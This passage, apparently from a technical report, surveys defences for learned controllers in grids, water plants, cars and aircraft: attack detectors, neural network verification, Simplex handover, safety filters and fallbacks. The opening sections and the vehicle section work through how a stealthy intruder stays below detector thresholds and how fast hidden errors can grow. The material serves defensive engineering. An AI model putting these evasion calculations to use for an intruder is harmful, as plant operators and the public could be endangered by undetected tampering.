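An intruder who knows the thresholds can stay just below them. Against the single-reading test, the intruder can add 10 millimetres of hidden error every minute. If the controller holds the reported level at 3.0 metres, the water reaches the rim at 3.4 metres in 40 minutes. Against CUSUM, which has a similar false-alarm rate, the intruder can use up the 13-millimetre threshold once and must then keep to the allowance of 3 millimetres a minute, so the tank takes over two hours to overflow.

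Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues turned this comparison into a general measure in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). They assume an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who adapts whenever the defender changes any of them. The detection rate against such an attacker is always zero, so it cannot distinguish a good detector from a bad one. They instead plot the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause against the average time between false alarms. The better detector allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms. They prefer that time to a false-alarm percentage because a rate of 0.1% means little without knowing how often the detector makes a decision.

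Urbina and colleagues took their measurements at SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a room-sized treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. One of its tanks closes its inlet at 0.8 metres and overflows at 1.1, so an attacker has to hide a 0.3-metre rise to cause a spill. In 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes, single-reading tests allowed large spills unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were constant. CUSUM prevented a spill with 170 minutes between false alarms. That is eight or nine false alarms a day from one tank, a rate Urbina and colleagues call tolerable. The estimate is rough, because the eight hours of attack-free data would have contained only about three false alarms.

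The model of the process matters as much as the test. Another stage of the plant doses acid, and water with a pH below 5 damages the filter membranes. A simple linear model with the CUSUM test caught every ordinary attack the researchers tried, so an assessor might have accepted it. Even with a more detailed linear model, however, an adaptive attacker could push the pH below 5 in under three minutes. The best nonlinear model delayed this to over five minutes, but no model prevented it indefinitely.

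Nearly all the earlier research that Urbina and colleagues reviewed used tests that check one reading at a time. These tests did worse than tests that combine readings over time in the team's testbed, in records from a large American water facility and in simulations of grid frequency.

Their measure also has a gap, because an attacker may not need to avoid alarms altogether. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes attacks that raise no alarms from "hidden" attacks, which raise them exactly as often as normal operation does. If operators are used to dismissing eight alarms a day, eight a day during an attack will not worry them, so the attacker can sometimes exceed the alarm threshold without arousing suspicion.

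The useful figure for a requirement is how far the true value can move from the reported one, undetected, between independent checks. In the tank example, the hidden error can reach 13 + 60 × 3 = 193 millimetres in an hour, less than half the 400 available, so the hourly dipstick check is enough. That depends on the state of the process. When the reported level is 3.3 metres, only 100 millimetres remain, and an undetected attack could use them up in 29 minutes. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) describes a method that calculates how soon an attack could cause damage without being detected. The method issues a warning when that time falls below one limit and a more serious warning when it falls below a shorter one. The operator can then lower the level or send someone to look before there is any evidence of an attack.

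### A neural network trained on the power-flow equations

Some researchers want an estimator that stays close to the true state even when the residual test finds nothing wrong. *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, from April 2026, tests a physics-informed neural network, whose training penalises answers that break physical equations. The network estimates the voltage and angle at every bus in a standard 118-bus test grid from readings of the power entering or leaving each bus. It also produces a cleaned-up version of those readings.

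The training minimises four losses. Two measure how far the estimated voltages and angles are from the correct ones. The other two, for active and reactive power, take the estimated voltages and angles, calculate the power that they imply, and compare it with the network's own cleaned-up readings. For active power at bus i, the equation is

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ))

where V is voltage, θ is angle, and G and B describe the lines.

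The losses are hard to combine because their sizes change during training. The network therefore learns a number s for each loss L and minimises the sum of ½e^(−2s)L + s. A large s reduces the weight of a loss that is hard to lower, while the added s stops training from shrinking all the weights towards zero. A further penalty discourages too low a weight on the physics.

The researchers trained the network only on 14,822 snapshots of normal operation. They then falsified readings in three zones of 10 to 16 buses each. The basic attack distorted the apparent state as much as possible while satisfying the power-flow equations and staying under the alarm threshold. A stricter version also kept each bus's residual almost the same as before the attack. The table gives the average voltage error in thousandths of the nominal voltage and the average angle error in thousandths of a radian.

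| How the network weighs the losses | Basic attack | Residual-matching attack |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the weights during training | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Fixed weights, tuned beforehand | 6.4 | 17.6 |
| Final learned weights, fixed from the start | 11.7 | 26.4 |
| Earlier fixed-weight design, retrained | 14.0 | 45.1 |

Learned weights cut the error by 55% compared with tuned fixed weights, and they did best in every zone. This is strong evidence about how to train such a network, but weaker evidence that a utility should use one, because all the baselines are neural networks and none is weighted least squares, the method that control rooms already use. The averages cover all 118 buses, although the attacks affected at most 16, so the error inside an attacked zone could be several times larger. The attacker knew the grid but did not design the attacks against this network.

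When false readings match another possible state of the grid, the equations cannot distinguish that state from the true one. The network can still do better than chance, presumably because it has learned what this grid normally looks like and adjusts unusual readings towards that. This adjustment could mislead operators when the grid really is in an unusual state, such as during a storm, and the tests did not cover that case.

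Simulated results like these may not carry over to a substation. In their task force report, Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that detectors validated only in idealised grid models often fail when exposed to real protection logic, measurement noise and delays. Detectors transfer much more reliably when they have been tested with real controllers connected to a simulated grid.

### Process rules in water treatment

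Where a treatment plant has no exact balance to check, a detector can use the controllers' rules instead. Much of the research uses recordings from SWaT, whose six stages run from raw water storage through chemical dosing and filtration to reverse osmosis. The best-known recording has readings from 51 sensors and actuators, taken every second over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks.

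The rules could be taken from the controllers' program, but security contractors often cannot see it. Some state-owned operators classify the code as confidential, and some vendors withhold it even from the plants that run it. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav et al., 2025) instead recovers the rules from a controller's inputs and outputs. It uses symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces the controller's commands. A neural network proposes the formulas, and its training rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. The search also discards probable outliers and allows for controllers that switch between modes.

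On SWaT, the search took about four hours and found 15 rules that held throughout the normal data. One rule uses two chemical analysers and a flow meter to predict when a dosing pump should run. When an attacker switched that pump off, the pump's state no longer matched the prediction, and an operator could see which rule had failed. The detector scored 0.83 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, while the best of nine neural methods scored 0.76. On a more generous measure, which counts a whole attack as caught after a single alarm, the detector scored 0.93. The detector flagged 0.68% of normal readings, or about ten minutes' worth a day.

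Zhou and colleagues assume that the sensors can be trusted and the controller may not be, whereas tests for false readings rest on the opposite assumption. Eleven of the 36 attacks falsified sensors with no fixed relation to any pump or valve, so the recovered formulas could not detect them. For those sensors, the detector checked only that readings stayed within a range, such as 780 to 1,020 millimetres for a tank level, and it would miss a slow drift inside that range. The method also requires a controller that a short formula can describe. A pump with an on/off switch meets that requirement, but learned dosing models like K-water's probably do not.

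Joshi, Zahid and colleagues (2026), in *Ti-iLSTM*, put a detector on the kind of small computer that controls a plant. It is a recurrent network with 16 units that reads 10 of SWaT's 51 signals over a few seconds. Instead of using the recorded attacks, the researchers labelled the data with three rules:

- A running pump should change the level in its tank.
- An open valve should produce a flow.
- A sensor should respond when the equipment connected to it switches on or off.

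The network scored 0.98 on SWaT and 0.957 on WADI, a water distribution testbed, without retraining. It used about 709 megabytes of memory on an industrial controller with 4 gigabytes.

Those scores are hard to interpret as attack detection because they measure how well the network imitates the three rules, which a controller could run directly in a few lines of code. The rules also seem to flag a good deal of normal operation, since they labelled 45% of the SWaT sample and 60% of the WADI data as anomalous. For example, it is normal for the level to stay steady while a pump runs if inflow matches outflow. The memory measurement is still useful evidence that a small network fits on such a device, but Joshi and colleagues did not measure real-time latency, so they have not yet shown that the detector would meet a deadline.

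Nobody is likely to write out by hand every relationship between signals in a plant that has thousands of them. Urbina and colleagues found 4,310 significantly correlated pairs of signals in the American facility's records. If an attacker could falsify only one signal in a strongly correlated pair, a model that used both signals limited undetected manipulation more than a model of one signal did.

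None of these methods detects an attacker who controls both the sensors and the actuators. Such an attacker can report the readings that the commands should have produced while the pumps do something else. The residuals then stay at zero, and the controller's rules appear to hold.

### Cross-checks in vehicles

Several of a car's sensors measure the same object in different ways, so their readings can be checked against each other even though a car has no power-flow equations. A camera gives the object's direction and appearance. Radar gives its distance and, from the frequency shift of the returning signal, its closing speed. Lidar, which scans with a laser, gives its distance and shape. The car's wheel and motion sensors indicate how far the car itself has moved.

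Each pair of physically related measurements yields a residual, the amount by which they disagree. If a car approaches a stationary lorry at 30 metres a second, the distance should shrink by 1.5 metres between frames 50 milliseconds apart. Radar should report a closing speed of 30 metres a second, and the lorry's width in the image should double when the distance halves. A false lidar echo that stays 80 metres ahead contradicts the car's motion within a few frames.

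Some of these checks are much tighter than others. If a camera measures distance to within 10%, it can be off by 8 metres at 80 metres, so it cannot detect a 5-metre error in a lidar reading. It measures direction far more accurately, and with an error of 0.1 degrees it can locate the lorry to within 14 centimetres sideways at that distance.

Cross-checks work best when the attack affects only one kind of sensor. Lidar would presumably still have registered the car whose printed roof pattern fooled the camera detector in *ARMOR*. But in 2021, researchers designed printable 3D objects whose shape prevented both a camera network and a lidar network from detecting them.

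When two sensors disagree, the car also has to decide which to believe. If it brakes for an obstacle that either sensor reports, it misses fewer real ones but brakes for every false detection, which is dangerous in dense traffic. If it waits for both to agree, an attacker can hide a pedestrian by blinding only one. A third sensor allows a majority vote, which works as long as the attacker can deceive only one. Heavy rain can degrade the camera and the lidar together, so their failures aren't independent, and an engineer shouldn't multiply their separate failure rates to estimate how often both fail.

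Accumulating evidence takes time here too. At 20 frames a second, waiting for three disagreeing frames in a row uses 0.15 of the 0.8 seconds the car had before it needed to brake for a lorry 80 metres away.

An attacker can also make the car's estimate of its own position drift slowly, as with the tank's level. Suppose the car's motion sensors can't detect a sideways error in the satellite position that grows by 0.1 metres a second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so an attacker who falsifies the satellite signal could move it over the lane line in about nine seconds. A camera that can see the lane markings provides an independent reading and reveals the drift almost at once, but it can't do this when snow covers the markings.

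### What stays hidden in each sector

| Sector | What can stay hidden | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Readings that together match another possible state | Protected meters that fix the state |
| Water | Slow drift within the tolerance, or false chemistry within its normal range | A float switch, dipstick or separate analyser |
| Road | An object that deceives every sensor covering that area, or slow drift in position | A different kind of sensor, or lane markings |
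| Rail | Odometer error that builds up between fixed points | Transponders on the track |
| Air | A consistent false track in the positions that an aircraft reports | Radar, or signal timing at several ground stations |

The sectors differ most in how quickly a hidden error can grow. A grid's residual test examines one snapshot at a time, so a false but self-consistent set of readings can introduce a large error all at once, unless the operator also checks for sudden changes. A grid operator who relies only on snapshots therefore needs protected meters in every snapshot. The hidden error in the tank grows by millimetres a minute, which leaves time for a person to check, so an hourly independent reading is enough. In the car, the error grows by centimetres a second, so an independent reading is needed every second or so.

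## Keeping the model's commands within safe limits

A learned model can issue a dangerous command even when every reading it receives is accurate. An engineer can prove before deployment that no input within a stated range produces an output beyond a limit. Alternatively, the engineer can add a safety filter, a component that checks each command during operation and replaces it if it could lead to an unsafe state.

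A safety proof holds only within the verified region and only for the exact network analysed, so it no longer applies after retraining. A safety filter works with any network, including one substituted by an intruder, but it needs a correct model of the process, accurate measurements and enough time for its corrections to take effect.

### A proof for two neurons

Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a tiny network at the waterworks sets an extra chlorine dose y, in milligrams per litre, from x, the amount by which the water's chlorine demand exceeds its usual 1 milligram per litre:

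y = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

The verified region is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the extra dose must not exceed 0.6.

To find the exact worst case, the engineer gives each neuron a variable b that equals 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The second neuron's input, z = x − 0.5, lies between −1.5 and 0.5. Its output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 0.5b, h ≤ z + 1.5(1 − b)

These conditions force h to equal z when b is 1 and to be zero when b is 0. A mixed-integer solver, which can handle yes-or-no variables alongside ordinary ones, then looks for the largest y. When both neurons are off, y is zero. When only the first is on, y equals x and has a maximum of 0.5. When both are on, y is 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5. The second neuron cannot be on while the first is off, so the largest possible y is 0.5 and the limit holds.

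Each extra neuron can double the number of combinations. Solvers skip most of them, but the exact method still becomes impractical for large networks. A faster method called CROWN bounds each ReLU between two straight lines. Here the first neuron's output is never above the line 0.5(x + 1) and the second's is never below zero, so y is at most 0.5x + 0.5, which reaches 1. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the limit of 0.6. Replacing zero with the line 0.25(x − 0.5) as the second neuron's lower bound reduces the bound on y to 0.75, which is still too high. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 and bounding each part separately gives 0.5, which proves the limit. Verification programs repeat such splits until they prove the limit, find an input that breaks it or run out of time.

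This network would still be dangerous because, when chlorine demand is 1 milligram per litre above normal, it adds nothing to the usual dose of 2 milligrams per litre, which leaves no residual chlorine. The proof covers only the limit the engineer wrote down, so the dose needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

### Training a grid model against its own worst case

Grid operators regularly solve the AC optimal power flow problem, which means finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand while keeping voltages, line flows and generator outputs within limits. A neural network can approximate the answer far faster than a conventional solver, but it may break the limits. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained a network to minimise CROWN's bound on the worst violation as well as the network's errors on examples.

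Two designs were tested on grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. One predicts the generator settings and leaves a conventional program to calculate the rest of the grid's state. The other predicts the voltage at every bus, and formulas then give the line flows and generator outputs. The second design was about 6,800 to 60,000 times faster than the conventional solver, and a verifier can check all its operating limits. With the first design, the verifier can check only the generator settings, because it cannot trace bounds through the conventional program.

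After training, a stronger verifier recalculated the bounds under a time limit. The table shows voltage violations for the second design, measured as the amount beyond the limit as a fraction of nominal voltage. "Observed" is the largest violation in 5,000 test cases.

| Buses | Proved bound, ordinary training | Proved bound, new training | Observed, ordinary training | Observed, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
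| 57 | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 118 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 793 | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The true worst case lies between the observed violation and the proved bound. On the largest grid, that range was 0.01 to 53.0 before and 0.05 to 0.35 afterwards. The guarantee became about 150 times tighter, but the largest observed violation grew, so the network did not necessarily become 150 times safer. A possible violation of 0.35 is far too large for an operator to accept, as Giraud and colleagues more or less concede.

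Line-flow violations disappeared on the 57-bus grid, and the bounds on them fell at least sevenfold on the other grids. The bounds on generator output stayed high, at 4.66 per unit on the largest grid, where one unit is a reference value, usually 100 megawatts for power. Operators can reduce a generator setting to its limit if it is too high, but they can't set a line flow directly, because it depends on everything else on the grid.

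Training the voltage design for the largest grid took 28 hours instead of 20. The design was also less accurate, which the headline results don't show. The average mismatch between the real power a bus needed and the power the network's solution gave it rose from about 10% to 15%, although the total for the whole grid stayed within about 1%.

The verified region allows every customer's demand to vary independently between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. It includes combinations that never occur, such as one suburb at its minimum while the next is at its peak, and these may account for much of the remaining bound. It excludes demand below 60%, which could occur on a public holiday. The proof also assumes that the network's lines stay fixed, so an operator who takes one out of service needs a new proof.

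### Searching for failures instead

Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, used an optimiser to look for inputs that make a network's errors as large as possible. The network predicts the state of a 14-bus test grid from the power and voltage settings. It has about 7.5 million parameters and passes information between neighbouring buses.

The search found errors of up to 3.7 per unit in reactive power, the part of the power that flows back and forth and supports voltage. That is 370 megavars on the usual scale, about five times the test grid's total reactive demand. Voltage errors reached 0.08 per unit. The mean squared error was 0.0003 on the training data but 0.7 on the inputs the search found, so an accuracy test on ordinary cases would have given little warning.

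Parker also looked for the smallest change to a training case that would make the network predict an acceptable voltage, at least 0.94 per unit, when the true value was 0.90 or less. In one case, changing the voltage setting at a single bus by 0.04 was enough. Most cases needed changes to no more than two inputs. An operator relying on this network could cause such an error through an ordinary decision, without any attacker.

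Of the 90 searches for small changes, 64 succeeded. The network may still fail near the other 26 cases, because the optimiser explores only from its starting point and can miss a failure elsewhere. The searches also kept customers' demand fixed, so worse errors probably exist. They prove only that the worst case is at least 3.7. An assessor can reject a network on the basis of a search, but needs an upper limit on the worst case, which CROWN can prove, to accept one.

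Nobody seems to have calculated a useful upper limit for this larger network. The networks that Giraud and colleagues verified have three hidden layers with at most 250 neurons each. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, also describes scaling as a serious problem for formal verification.

For a model with few inputs, an engineer can check every case on a fine grid of input values. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The table of correct advice is too large for current flight computers, so the networks compress it. The networks reproduce at least 97% of the entries, and a small lookup table overrides the network wherever it is wrong. Together, the networks and lookup table were almost a thousand times smaller than the original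 table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

The result is correct for every listed case, but a real encounter usually falls between listed cases, so the developer must also show that rounding to a listed case is safe. The full aircraft systems have up to 10,000 times as many cases. A computer can check all 100 million cases for a dosing model with four inputs at 100 levels each, but a 118-bus grid with 99 separate customer loads has far too many cases to check, even at two levels per load.

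### Handing over to a simpler controller

With the Simplex arrangement, engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network. The learned model normally runs the plant, but a monitor switches to a simpler controller, which engineers can analyse fully, when the plant approaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover. *GURU* (2026) credits the idea to a 2001 paper by Sha and traces its later use in flight control and spacecraft.

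The two controllers don't have to do the same job equally well, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes as fundamental to Simplex. The simple one might do no more than stop a pump. A second copy of the learned model would be a poor substitute for the simple controller because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, copies share their design faults.

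The monitor needs a definition of the set of states from which the simple controller can recover. For simple equipment, engineers can calculate part of this set with standard stability methods. If they can prove recovery for only a small part of it, the monitor has to switch early and the plant loses much of the benefit of the learned model. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge the set by choosing between several simple controllers as conditions change.

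*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Simplex system built for a balancing pendulum and a small rover. The neural network runs under Linux in one isolated part of a chip. The monitor, the simple controller and the connections to sensors and motors are in another, so an intruder who takes over Linux does not automatically gain access to the motors. The monitor can also switch to the simple controller when the network's output is late. In the tests, the simple controller prevented faults in the network from affecting the machines.

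Nesti and colleagues warn that repeatedly switching between two controllers can itself make a system unstable, and that the designer has to account for the delay between the two parts of the chip.

### The last safe level in the tank

In the tank above the town, the learned model runs the pump, and the simple controller closes the inlet valve. The rim is at 3.4 metres and the floor area is 50 square metres. Suppose the monitor reads the level once a minute, the valve takes 5 minutes to close and the gauge is accurate to within 5 centimetres. The delay is then at most 6 minutes, or 0.1 hours. The last safe reading is

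rim − fastest rise × delay − gauge error

At its usual rate of 0.8 metres an hour, the level gains 8 centimetres during the delay, so the valve could start to close at a reading of 3.27 metres. If the town suddenly stops drawing water, the level rises by 2 metres an hour and gains 20 centimetres. The monitor must therefore start closing the valve at 3.15 metres. This threshold is slightly cautious because the calculation treats the valve as fully open until it has closed.

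The threshold has to allow for wear. If deposits slow the valve by 7% a year, the rate Dearden suggested for dirty service, the valve will take 9.8 minutes to close after ten years. The last safe reading then falls to 2.99 metres, below the tank's normal operating level of 3.0 metres, so the valve would keep closing in ordinary use. The waterworks has to overhaul the valve before then or run the tank at a lower level.

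To avoid rapid switching, the monitor can wait until the level has fallen to, say, 2.9 metres before returning control to the model. At the usual net inflow, the tank then takes about 19 minutes to reach the threshold again.

### Slowing down before the limit

Closing a valve is abrupt. With a variable-speed pump, a filter can instead reduce the flow as the water approaches the rim, using a control-barrier condition. The engineer defines a margin m that is positive in every safe state, here 3.4 metres minus the level, and requires

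dm/dt ≥ −γm

where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never reaches zero. For the tank, 50 × dm/dt equals outflow minus inflow. The condition therefore becomes

inflow ≤ outflow + 50γm

If γ is 2 per hour and the town draws 60 cubic metres an hour, the pump may deliver 100 when the level is 3.0 metres, 80 at 3.2 and 60 at the rim. At 3.2 metres, the filter reduces a command of 95 to 80 and passes a command of 70 unchanged. With a smaller γ, the filter starts to slow the pump earlier. The formula assumes that the pump responds at once, so a filter for a slow pump must use the level predicted for the end of the delay.

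For a plant with many commands and limits, the filter usually solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the one requested. Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can make commands switch rapidly back and forth, while Simplex depends on the size of the recoverable set the engineer can prove. Simplex is the easier choice for a tank with an on-off pump. A filter that intervenes gradually seems better suited to a car or an aircraft, where a sudden change of control can itself be dangerous.

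The condition also works only if some available command can satisfy it. A car travelling at 30 metres a second, 50 metres from a lorry, still has a positive margin, but it needs 56 metres to stop on a dry road. The margin therefore has to measure the distance left after braking. For complicated systems, the hard part is finding a margin that accounts for every limit on the equipment.

### What aviation does

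Military aircraft already carry a system that rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a collision with the ground. Aviation engineers call this general approach runtime assurance, and it can supervise a pilot or software.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual version on a modified F-16 fighter. Their filter repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, from the aircraft's current state. It calculates

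safety value = min{ end margin, smallest margin along the way }

The first term is positive if the manoeuvre ends in a state that the backup controller can hold indefinitely. The second is positive if the aircraft stays within every limit until the manoeuvre ends. This generalises the tank calculation, with the manoeuvre replacing the closing valve.

As the safety value approaches zero, the filter mixes the two commands:

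command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ is 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, and 1 at the limit, where the backup takes over. The computer only has to take a weighted average, so it doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem during flight.

The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, with limits on altitude, acceleration and flight area. The filter kept the aircraft within all of them, even when the pilot tried to break them. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, though 14 scenarios are far too few to establish a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion flight hours. A person flew the aircraft in every test, so the flights did not show how the filter handles the rapid or strange commands a neural network might give.

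Airliners leave more to people. Their standard collision-avoidance system warns the pilots and recommends a manoeuvre, which they then fly.

The same approach is harder to apply where no single action is safe or the filter can't know enough about its surroundings.

| Sector | Simple backup action | What the filter has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Keep generators within fixed limits, or trip a line | Line capacities, switch positions, where the power will flow instead |
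| Water | Close a valve or stop a pump | Fastest possible rise, slowest valve |
| Road | Brake in the lane | Road grip and every obstacle ahead |
| Rail | Apply the brakes | Speed, position and weakest likely braking |
| Air | Level the wings and climb | Terrain, other aircraft, limits of the aircraft |

Safe limits are probably easiest to enforce on railways, where automatic train protection has long braked trains whose drivers go too fast. It still depends on an estimate of how well the train can brake. A train at 300 km/h that normally stops in 3.5 kilometres needs 4.3 kilometres if wet rails weaken its braking by a fifth. On the grid, disconnecting an overloaded line shifts its power onto other lines, which may then overload too.

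### A fast battery controller without a filter

Checking every command takes time, so some designers prefer to train the model to stay within the limits on its own. In *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to control large batteries after an attacker forces up to four generators to reduce their output. They used constrained reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error, with penalties for breaking the limits.

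Early in training, a filter replaced each unacceptable command with the nearest acceptable one. The researchers gradually reduced the filter's influence to zero so that the network would learn the limits itself. They left the filter out of the finished controller because it was too slow.

On simulated 30-bus and 57-bus grids, the controller met every limit in all 500 test scenarios and took 0.21 milliseconds per decision. Its costs differed from those of the conventional optimiser by 5.2% and 2.0% on average. In one illustrated attack, the flow on a line rose to about 252 megawatts, compared with normal flows of roughly 8 to 35, and the batteries brought it back within the line's limit.

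Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, 500 successes would only show with 95% confidence that the controller fails less than about 0.6% of the time. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues' mathematical results don't rule out such failures, since they describe what happens if training converges under several conditions, and nobody verified the finished network. The controller also received the true state of the grid in these tests.

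An engineer could keep the filter by letting the network propose a command and having a separate program check it, at least where the deadline is longer than a few tenths of a second. The conventional optimiser was 817 times slower than the neural network. If that figure is a ratio of running times, the optimiser needed about 0.17 seconds, which would fit within the 1.3 seconds available in the earlier example of falling frequency. Checking one proposed command should take less time than finding the best one.

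### A digital twin with a veto

*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) keeps its safety check in place during operation. The system protects a water treatment plant by regularly changing its controllers' network addresses, so that an intruder's map of the network goes out of date. Each change can delay a control message and briefly leave a valve or dosing pump in the wrong position. The check therefore determines when an address change is safe, but it does not cover the commands sent to the valves.

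The check uses a digital twin, a model that runs alongside the plant. This twin is a neural network that predicts two tank levels and the water's acidity for the next ten seconds. BALLAST widens each forecast by the twin's usual error plus a safety margin. It rejects the address change if the widened forecast leaves the permitted range or if the change would take more than 50 milliseconds to install.

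The researchers tested it on an emulation of SWaT, the treatment plant in Singapore, in 50 runs of half an hour.

| Measure | BALLAST | Similar system without a twin |
|---|---|---|
| Times the plant left its permitted range | 0 | 5 |
| Control messages lost | 0.08% | 5.9% |
| Intruder's probes that found a live address | 14.8% | 12.4% |

With fixed addresses, 99.5% of the intruder's probes found a live address. Deciding on and installing a change took 21.9 milliseconds on average. The slowest 1% figures for each step add up to 37.1 milliseconds, which is still within the limit. When the researchers removed only the veto, the plant left its range eight times.

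With zero failures in 50 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% per run. At that rate, a plant running all day would leave its range about three times a day. The timing results also come from a software network on a workstation. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues cite measurements showing that some commercial network switches confirmed a change up to 400 milliseconds before it took effect.

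They also acknowledge that the twin may be unnecessary. An address change disturbs the network for a fraction of a second, while a tank changes over minutes, so a simple rule that allows address changes only when the plant is near its normal state might work as well. They did not test such a rule.

The same ten-second forecast would be too short to protect the town's tank from a bad pump command. The tank's level rises by at most 6 millimetres in that time, but the inlet valve takes five minutes to close. A filter's forecast must cover at least the time its slowest corrective action takes.

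### When the filter's own model is wrong

Critics can fairly say that filters only move the problem, since a filter is no better than its process model and its measurements. BALLAST provides some direct evidence. When the researchers set the twin's pump to be 10% weaker than the real one, the plant left its range once in 50 runs. An error in the twin's value for the inlet valve's friction raised that to three, and a combination of errors raised it to five, the same as with no twin.

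The tank's filter can fail in the same way. If the waterworks installs a pump that delivers 130 cubic metres an hour and nobody updates the threshold, the water can rise by up to 26 centimetres during the delay. A reading of 3.15 metres can mean a true level of 3.20, so the water could go 6 centimetres over the rim.

A filter doesn't need a model as detailed as the learned controller's. The threshold of 3.15 metres depends only on the pump's capacity, the tank's dimensions, the valve's closing time and the gauge's accuracy. It doesn't depend on the town's demand, which is hard for the learned model to predict. Using the metered demand would raise the threshold to 3.27 metres and gain 6 cubic metres of storage. But the filter would then fail if demand dropped suddenly or the meter was wrong, so the lower threshold seems better.

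Simple assumptions don't help if the level gauge is frozen or falsified, so the filter also needs a measurement that the learned model doesn't use.

The objection also applies to proofs. Giraud and colleagues' bounds cover every demand in the verified region, but they assume the reported demand is accurate. If someone falsifies the demand readings within that region, the network's settings can meet every limit for the reported demand while overloading the real grid. The equations also need correct line data, and a wrong resistance invalidates the proof just as it would cause errors in a filter.

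If engineers have no reliable model of a process, they can measure its result and stop the process if the result is bad. The chlorine cut-off works this way, since its analyser measures the chlorine that remains after dosing. This method doesn't work when a command causes harm before the process can be stopped.

Road vehicles are the hardest case for a filter. The physics of braking is simple, but the filter also needs data on what is in front of the car, which may have to come from another neural network. If no sensor detects a pedestrian, the filter will calculate a speed that is safe only if the road is empty. *Science of Safe AI* describes the general problem as a lack of ground truth at run time. *Synergistic Simplex* extends the Simplex idea from control to perception, where this problem arises, but a simpler detector can protect only against the obstacles it can detect.

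## Choosing what happens when the model or its defence fails

When a safety filter closes a valve or brakes a car, it leaves the system in a new condition that can also cause harm. Closing the inlet valve stops the tank above the town from overflowing, but the town then drains it in two and a half hours. The engineer therefore has to choose a fallback (the simpler controller, procedure or person that takes over from the model) and work out how long the fallback can last.

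Equipment is fail-safe if a failure puts it in a state that is safe without further control, as when a train's brakes come on. It is fail-operational if it continues its essential function after a failure, perhaps with reduced performance, as an aircraft must.

### Five fallbacks

The least disruptive fallback is to hold the last command. This suits short gaps, such as a few lost messages, in a process that changes slowly. The longest acceptable hold is

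distance to the limit / fastest rate of change − time the next fallback needs

When the water in the tank is at 3.0 metres, it is 0.4 metres below the rim, and it rises by 2 metres an hour if the town stops drawing any. The tank could then overflow after 12 minutes. The inlet valve takes 5 minutes to close, so the plant can hold the pump's last command for at most 7 minutes. A car travelling at 30 metres a second crosses the lane line in about a second if it holds its steering angle while a bend of 500 metres' radius straightens out. Holding the last command is also a bad choice if it may have come from an attacker, because doing so prolongs the attack.

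A simpler controller, like the one in a Simplex arrangement, can run for days or weeks if the process stays within the controller's range. The waterworks could replace its learned dosing model with a fixed dose of 3 milligrams per litre. That leaves at least the required residual of 0.5 for any chlorine demand up to 2.5, well above the 1.8 that followed heavy rain. On an ordinary day it leaves a residual of 2, which is within the US limit of 4, though customers may taste it.

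Handing over to a person works if that person has time to notice the alarm, understand the state of the process and act. A waterworks operator usually has that time. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft had no learned model and could still fly, but the crew misunderstood what it was doing, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later. Even a well-prepared person can stay in control only until their shift ends, unless someone else is available to relieve them.

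Reducing the service gives the remaining controls more time. A train that slows from 300 to 40 km/h needs about 60 metres to stop instead of 3.5 kilometres, so the driver can rely on sight to stop in time. If the waterworks halves its flow, water takes about twice as long to cross the chlorine tank, and the cut-off has 42 minutes to act instead of 21. Reduced service is acceptable for as long as the people who depend on it can manage with less.

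Stopping is acceptable only if the stopped condition is safe and stays safe. It is often the best response when the defence itself fails. For example, the chlorine cut-off can have a spring that closes the outlet whenever the cut-off loses power. This prevents a blown fuse from letting under-dosed water through, but the town will lose its supply if power isn't restored before the reservoir empties.

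A system can try several fallbacks in turn, but each one adds to the delay. The waterworks has time to hold a command, call an operator and then close a valve, but the car with 0.8 seconds to spare has to go straight to braking.

### Where stopping is safe

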